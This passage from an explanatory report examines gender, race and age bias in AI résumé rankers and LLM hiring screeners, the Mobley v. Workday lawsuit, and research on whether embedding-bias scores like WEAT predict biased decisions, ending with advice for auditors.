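It is also unclear how much of the movement came from personal details. Before the embedding step, a language model reduces each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education, so names should not normally reach the ranker. The model may summarise two versions of a résumé slightly differently for reasons unrelated to sex or age. A control version with an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, would have shown how far candidates move when sex and age stay the same.

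The audit's main fairness threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's rate as a warning sign. Every version passed, with ratios of 0.84 to 0.92, but these ratios are the shares of the original shortlist that remained after the change, not selection rates. The selection rate is always 10%, because each version fills ten places from its own 100 candidates. The John and Mary case requires both to be in the same list, as in Wilson and Caliskan's test.

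### Screeners that answer yes or no

Employers can also ask a generative model to judge each applicant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 6,000 real job postings from large US companies, each with four pairs of invented applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call each applicant. The team then made similar comparisons between women and men.

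The table shows six of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours White or male applicants. The last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Model and release date | "Yes" answers | White–Black gap | Male–female gap | Different answers within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
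| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 favoured White names, like the human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap, and none significantly favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that when realistic details brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's 2025 hiring tests, it also favoured Black and female candidates.

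The evidence for the reversal comes from a single 2023 model, so it is weak for that generation as a whole. The evidence that later models no longer favour White names in this task is much stronger, because it comes from models by eight developers.

Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini answered differently for the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, a larger share than with GPT-3.5. It favoured the White applicant in 871 of them and the Black applicant in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same request. Repeating each request would show how many.

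### Why this does not settle how rankers behave

Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from post-training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users, but they did not test this. If they are right, the embedding models may not share the improvement, because E5 and SFR are built on a version of Mistral that only predicts the next word and were then trained to place matching texts close together. An embedding model returns a vector, so it can't refuse a request or decide to disregard a name.

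A yes-or-no screener judges each applicant separately and can accept any number of them, as GPT-3.5 did when it accepted 91%. A ranker that selects 10% has a fixed number of places, so a small change in one applicant's score can push another applicant out. If an employer uses embeddings to choose 200 applicants and a chat model to read their résumés, even a perfectly fair chat model can't help the applicant ranked 201st, because it never reads that résumé.

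The same model can favour different groups depending on the question. Keita and colleagues asked five generative models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in female and male versions with the same qualifications. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. In Gao's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's answer was "yes" more often for women, but here its salary estimates were $899 higher for men.

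The salary comparison isolates gender less well than the yes-or-no comparison, because the male résumés also used words such as "technical" and the female ones words such as "understanding". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the salary estimates in some models. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap between male and female estimates.

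A screening program may also show no gap between groups because it scores everyone alike, which makes it useless to an employer. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms with résumés that did not match the job. Several that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Wilson and Caliskan's ranker passed this basic check, since it ranked résumés from the right occupation higher.

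Wilson and Caliskan's test still needs to be repeated with the embedding models of 2026. The new experiment would need to match names by how often the full name occurs, and to report the difference in selection rates as well as the number of significant tests.

### What is known about systems in use

Outsiders rarely get to test commercial hiring systems. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that nobody had independently audited an AI résumé screener for race or gender bias. They mention one audit done with a vendor's cooperation, which found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise.

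The largest set of results from a system in use is also reassuring, but the researchers are affiliated with the platform they studied. Webster describes the study, by Kassir and colleagues, in which 60 models assessed about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The selection rate for Black candidates was 0.93 times that for White candidates, and the rate for women was 0.98 times that for men. The platform's developers built fairness into the models' training. The models are also specific to each job, so the results are weak evidence of how a general-purpose embedding would treat candidates when ranking résumés by cosine similarity.

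The outcome for candidates depends as much on how recruiters use a ranking as on the ranking itself. None of the ranking experiments above included recruiters, so they cannot show whether people correct a biased order or follow it. Recruiters can overrule an applicant's score if they read the résumé, but a recruiter who opens only the first 20 of 500 applications has no chance to correct the scores of the other 480.

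This question is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a company that sells hiring software. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says Workday's system rejected him hundreds of times. In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court called the standard for this preliminary approval a low bar. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Hoff's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026).

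The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue Workday as a class, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes the June ruling as the go-ahead for a class action. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this request and also asked the judge to dissolve the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

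The plaintiffs challenge three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. These features could work by ranking similarity, but the descriptions do not show whether any of them uses embeddings. Workday says that two different companies built them and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

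Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its software scored the great majority of people in the age group. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and nearly 500 that did not. That comparison can't rule out discrimination, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would look at how often applicants from different groups got interviews, with and without the features.

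These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

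## Does a biased embedding predict a biased decision?

Anyone can download an embedding and run the WEAT on it. If the result predicted how a system built on that embedding treats people, auditors would have an easy substitute for testing the system itself. Debiasing also depends on this link, since changing the vectors helps an applicant only if it changes decisions. Researchers call a bias score computed from the vectors alone an intrinsic metric, and one computed from a downstream system's output an extrinsic metric.

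Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test, but it widened the gap between women and men in Prost and colleagues' profession classifier. Researchers need many embeddings with different amounts of bias to find out whether measures of bias in embeddings usually correlate with measures of bias in decisions.

### Making embeddings more biased on purpose

When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they knew of no study that had tested whether a biased embedding predicts a biased decision. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made some copies less biased and others more biased, using two methods. The first edits the corpus before training. To reduce bias, it deletes some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase bias, it deletes sentences that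 contradict the stereotype, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". The second method, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. To reduce bias, the researchers treated "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To increase bias, they swapped the two lists.

The team then built a system on each embedding, keeping the vectors fixed during training, and compared the WEAT effect size with the system's performance gap between groups. They measured this gap in recall (the true positive rate) and in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

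The first task was coreference resolution, or deciding who a pronoun refers to, as in Zhao and colleagues' test. The second was hate-speech detection. The team compared English tweets aimed at men with those aimed at women, and looked at Spanish tweets aimed at women and at migrants.

No correlation held across all conditions. In coreference resolution, WEAT and the performance gap had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText embeddings. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so "childish" shares pieces with "child", and changing one word's vector also changes others. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that this makes the results less predictable.

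For English hate speech, the correlation between embedding bias and the recall gap was moderately positive when Attract-Repel was used and moderately negative when the corpus was edited. The two cancelled out when combined. With unmodified embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women when using fastText, but 4 points lower when using word2vec, although both had learned from the same tweets.

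In Spanish, no overall correlation was positive. These results are weaker evidence, because the team had fewer data points and had to write its own WEAT lists. Existing lists were literal translations that ignored grammatical gender. For example, "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel) are both feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie closer together.

The team left out hard debiasing because they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications, since it leaves a word's neighbours largely in place. The pronoun results of Zhao and colleagues contradict that expectation. Hard debiasing is also the best-known method, so the study would have been more informative if it had included it.

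### Matching the stereotypes

A low correlation can also mean that the two metrics measure different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) points out that one WEAT test in the 2021 study measured whether embeddings associate mathematics with men and the arts with women, while the coreference test concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could easily have one bias and not the other.

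They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings at different levels of bias and took the WEAT words from each task's data. For coreference, these were the occupations in the test sentences plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose by hand from words that were unusually frequent in hateful tweets or in tweets associated with one group. They added a comparison between tweets in White-sounding and African-American-sounding English.

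The table gives Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. In the first kind of coreference sentence, only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to, while in the second kind the grammar shows it.

| Task | Matched words, word2vec | Matched words, fastText | Standard WEAT lists, both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, from meaning | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
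| Coreference, from grammar | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

The WEAT predicts the ranking of coreference systems very well when the words are matched, even with fastText. RNSB, the measure based on a sentiment classifier, reached moderate correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 on the same task. Matching the words hardly helped for hate speech.

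Katô and Miyao used the matched words to measure bias and also, together with their nearest neighbours, to make the embeddings more or less biased. For the last column, they altered the embeddings with the standard lists instead. The comparison between matched and standard lists therefore varies both the measurement and the treatment. The standard lists may have failed partly because moving the vector for "algebra" has little effect on a system that is tested on "secretary". A fair comparison would score the same 45 embeddings with both sets of words.

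The high correlations also come from a task that closely resembles the WEAT. A coreference system links "she" to either "physician" or "secretary", and the WEAT compares the distances between words like these. A hate-speech detector instead classifies a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The choice of extrinsic metric can also hide the effect of a biased embedding. Suppose an embedding moves African American words closer to hateful ones, so a hate speech detector flags more African-American-sounding tweets. For that group, recall should rise because the detector catches more real hate speech, and precision should fall because it also raises more false alarms. F1, which combines the two, may barely change even though the system now censors more harmless tweets.

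A low WEAT score does not show that a system is unbiased, even where the correlation is strongest. In the coreference experiment, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the coreference test with the WEAT.

### Pretrained models and their task data

Most newer systems start from a pretrained language model, which developers then fine-tune, or train further on examples of one task. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 such models, including BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. For each metric, they calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with more variation on an intrinsic metric also had more on an extrinsic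 one. For toxicity and sentiment, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

Matching the test's words to the outcome helped here too. When the team replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in a WEAT-style test with non-toxic and toxic ones, eight of the test's nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the ninth stayed the same. The largest, for gender and toxicity in generated text, rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but it was based on only about a dozen models because the others were unsuited to generating text. Most of the nine correlations were still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

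Extrinsic metrics can be unreliable as well. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete sentences and varied its temperature, which controls how random the output is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of completions with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%. Intrinsic metrics for language models often disagree with one another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that results changed with the sentence templates and the choice of vectors.

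A correlation across models cannot show where a system's bias came from. To investigate this, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) altered the pretrained model RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on the scrubbed *Bias in Bios* biographies. The intrinsic metric was how much more probable the model made "she" than "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". The extrinsic metric was the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates in each occupation.

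Debiasing the model reduced the intrinsic score but left the classifier almost unchanged. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation recognised. The team also replaced RoBERTa with a copy that started from random weights and was trained only on the biographies. It was less accurate (80.4% instead of 86.3%), but its gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. Pretraining therefore cannot be the main source of this pattern.

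In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. A change in the intrinsic score as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. The two metrics were correlated (0.43 across occupations) because the web pages used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning contain many of the same stereotypes.

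Balancing the biographies may not help a developer close the gaps, which hardly changed when Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of women and men. The share of women probably stands in for something else in the biographies, such as differences in how women and men describe the same job.

Pretraining mattered more in their second task, detecting toxic comments. After the team deleted every comment that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people from the training data, the pretrained model's errors still followed nearly the same pattern as before (a correlation of 0.93). In a model without pretraining, that pattern disappeared. When the task's data contain no examples of a word, nothing in the data corrects the associations the model has already learned for it. This was also true when Speer's sentiment classifier scored "Mexican", since its training list contained only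 opinion words.

Earlier evidence favoured reducing bias before fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the effects of reducing bias in a model can carry over to later tasks, including predicting occupations. However, its method reduced bias while the model was learning another task, so it changed how the model made predictions. Steed's team instead removed a direction from the vectors, a change that later training can work around more easily.

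### The people who write a text and the people it describes

Even a perfect correlation between embedding bias and coreference errors might not show which users get worse service. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) object that the 2021 study compared sentences about women with sentences about men. They define fairness as equal performance for users, so they would compare texts written by women with texts written by men.

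They illustrate the difference with an imaginary country whose people come from the north, east, west and south. Southerners sometimes use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier has learned that "northern" is negative. If an engineer debiases the word to help northerners, the classifier misses some of the southerners' complaints, while its accuracy for northerners stays the same.

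The example leaves out any harm to the people being described. Northerners who run restaurants might well benefit if "northern" no longer lowered their review scores. In restaurant reviews, the customer writes the text and the restaurant bears the consequences, so comparing accuracy across groups of customers would not reveal the penalty on the word "Mexican". In hiring, the writer and the person affected are usually the same, because most applicants describe themselves.

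### Prompts, loans and surnames

Many developers now instruct a model with a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found much stronger correlations in this setting. They tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on the same kind of pronoun sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first by letting the model continue the text and then by asking a multiple-choice question. The two results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In tests of other stereotypes, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality.

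This is strong evidence that a prompt does not erase what a model has learned, but much weaker evidence that an intrinsic score predicts a decision about a person. Both measurements used the same weights and nearly the same sentences. The correlation also reflects only whether the same occupations lean the same way in both. In the largest Llama model, the multiple-choice question cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, yet the correlation was still 0.94. With one of the smaller models, Sivakumar and colleagues reversed the pattern (to a correlation of −0.62) by opening the prompt with statements such as "all flutists are men". They claim only correlation, not causation.

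A better test is to reduce a model's bias and see what happens to its decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1, the difference between the stereotypical and the opposite answer fell from 56 percentage points to 6.

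They then used the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions. In one version, they froze the model and trained a logistic classifier on its vectors, much as Speer had done with GloVe. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the shares of women and men who received the positive prediction from Llama 3.1.

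| Prediction | Frozen vectors, before | Frozen vectors, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 30.2 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 30.3 |
| Employment | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Credit | 7.9 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 11.8 |

Reducing intrinsic bias improved 47 of 54 fairness comparisons across all three models, but not in proportion to the bias removed. Removing nine tenths of the intrinsic bias narrowed the income gap by half a point at most, probably because the income records contain a large difference between women and men. The fine-tuned credit model got worse, though Arzaghi and colleagues note that the credit dataset is small.

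The largest mismatch between associations and decisions was found in eight recent chat models. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked the models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and others common. The elite names received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than the common ones. The models then scored 192 invented profiles, each shown with both kinds of surname, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

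Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference in status, 62 points, but its scores for the profiles differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was small enough to count as practically zero by a standard set in advance. The correlation between associations and decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The near-zero effects within individual models are much better evidence than this correlation.

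The association test also missed an effect that no measure of how strongly a name suggests wealth would have predicted. Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles with any surname lower scores than profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

### Labels, cut-offs and other components

A linear classifier shows why the two kinds of metric can diverge. If m₁ is the average vector of women's résumés and m₀ that of men's, the average difference between their scores is

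θ · (m₁ − m₀)

where θ is the vector of weights. The embedding largely determines the difference in brackets, but θ comes from the training labels. Suppose m₁ − m₀ is (0.1, 0). An employer whose records lead to θ = (−3, 1) gets a program that scores women 0.3 lower on average. With θ = (0, 3) the gap is zero, and with θ = (3, 1) women score 0.3 higher. All three employers could have used the same embedding with the same WEAT score. Labels can also produce a disparity without any embedding, as the bag-of-words classifier in *Bias in Bios* did.

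The cut-off then turns a difference in scores into a difference in outcomes. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each woman scores 0.02 less than a man with the same qualifications. At a cut-off of 0.5, the employer accepts 50% of men and 48% of women, a ratio of 0.96. At a cut-off of 0.95, with the same vectors and labels, it accepts 5% of men and 3% of women, a ratio of 0.60, which is well below the four-fifths guideline.

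Modern systems add further components, which Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied in chatbots that look up a document before answering. Their questions, such as "Who is a famous singer?", have both women and men as correct answers. They fine-tuned a text embedding model to retrieve documents about women more or less often, then combined each version with six language models. On a scale from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women), the bias of the whole system followed

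R = s × E + L + ε

where E is the bias of the embedding model, L that of the language model answering alone, s how strongly the retrieved document influences the answer, and ε everything else.

If s is 0.6, L is −0.5 and ε is zero (invented values), a neutral embedding model leaves the system with a bias of −0.5, towards men. The embedding model would need a bias of 0.83 towards women to bring the system to zero. In the real experiments, most of the embedding models that balanced the answers also leaned towards women. Those models would have failed an intrinsic test for bias, while a neutral model that left the system favouring men would have passed.

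Deliberately tilting the embedding model in a search for job candidates would favour applicants because of their sex, so it is a poor method for hiring. The correction would also be wrong once the company switched to a different language model, because s and L vary between models.

### What an auditor should measure

An auditor should first measure the decision that affects people, at the cut-off or list length the company uses. For hiring, the auditor should compare how many applicants from each group reach the shortlist and, where reliable judgements of suitability exist, how many suitable applicants the system misses. Average scores can hide differences in both. The auditor should also report precision and recall separately, because a combined score can stay the same while false alarms rise for one group.

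Comparing groups is not enough to show whether the system reacts to gender or ethnicity rather than to real differences between applicants. The auditor should therefore also change names, pronouns or cuisines in real texts and count how many résumés or restaurants cross the cut-off, using an irrelevant edit as a control. Testing versions without any name would have revealed the penalty in Qwen.

If a disparity appears, the auditor can look for its source by changing one component at a time. The auditor can retrain the model with a different embedding and the same labels to test the vectors, or with the original embedding and corrected labels to test the employer's records. Each version needs several training runs.

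Intrinsic metrics are still useful in this search because they are easy to compute and, with words taken from the task, can help identify which names or occupations to test first. A stereotype in the vectors may also matter in itself if people see it, for instance in search suggestions or generated text. But with a good WEAT score, the company still needs to test the decisions, and to repeat that test whenever it changes the model, the training data or the cut-off.
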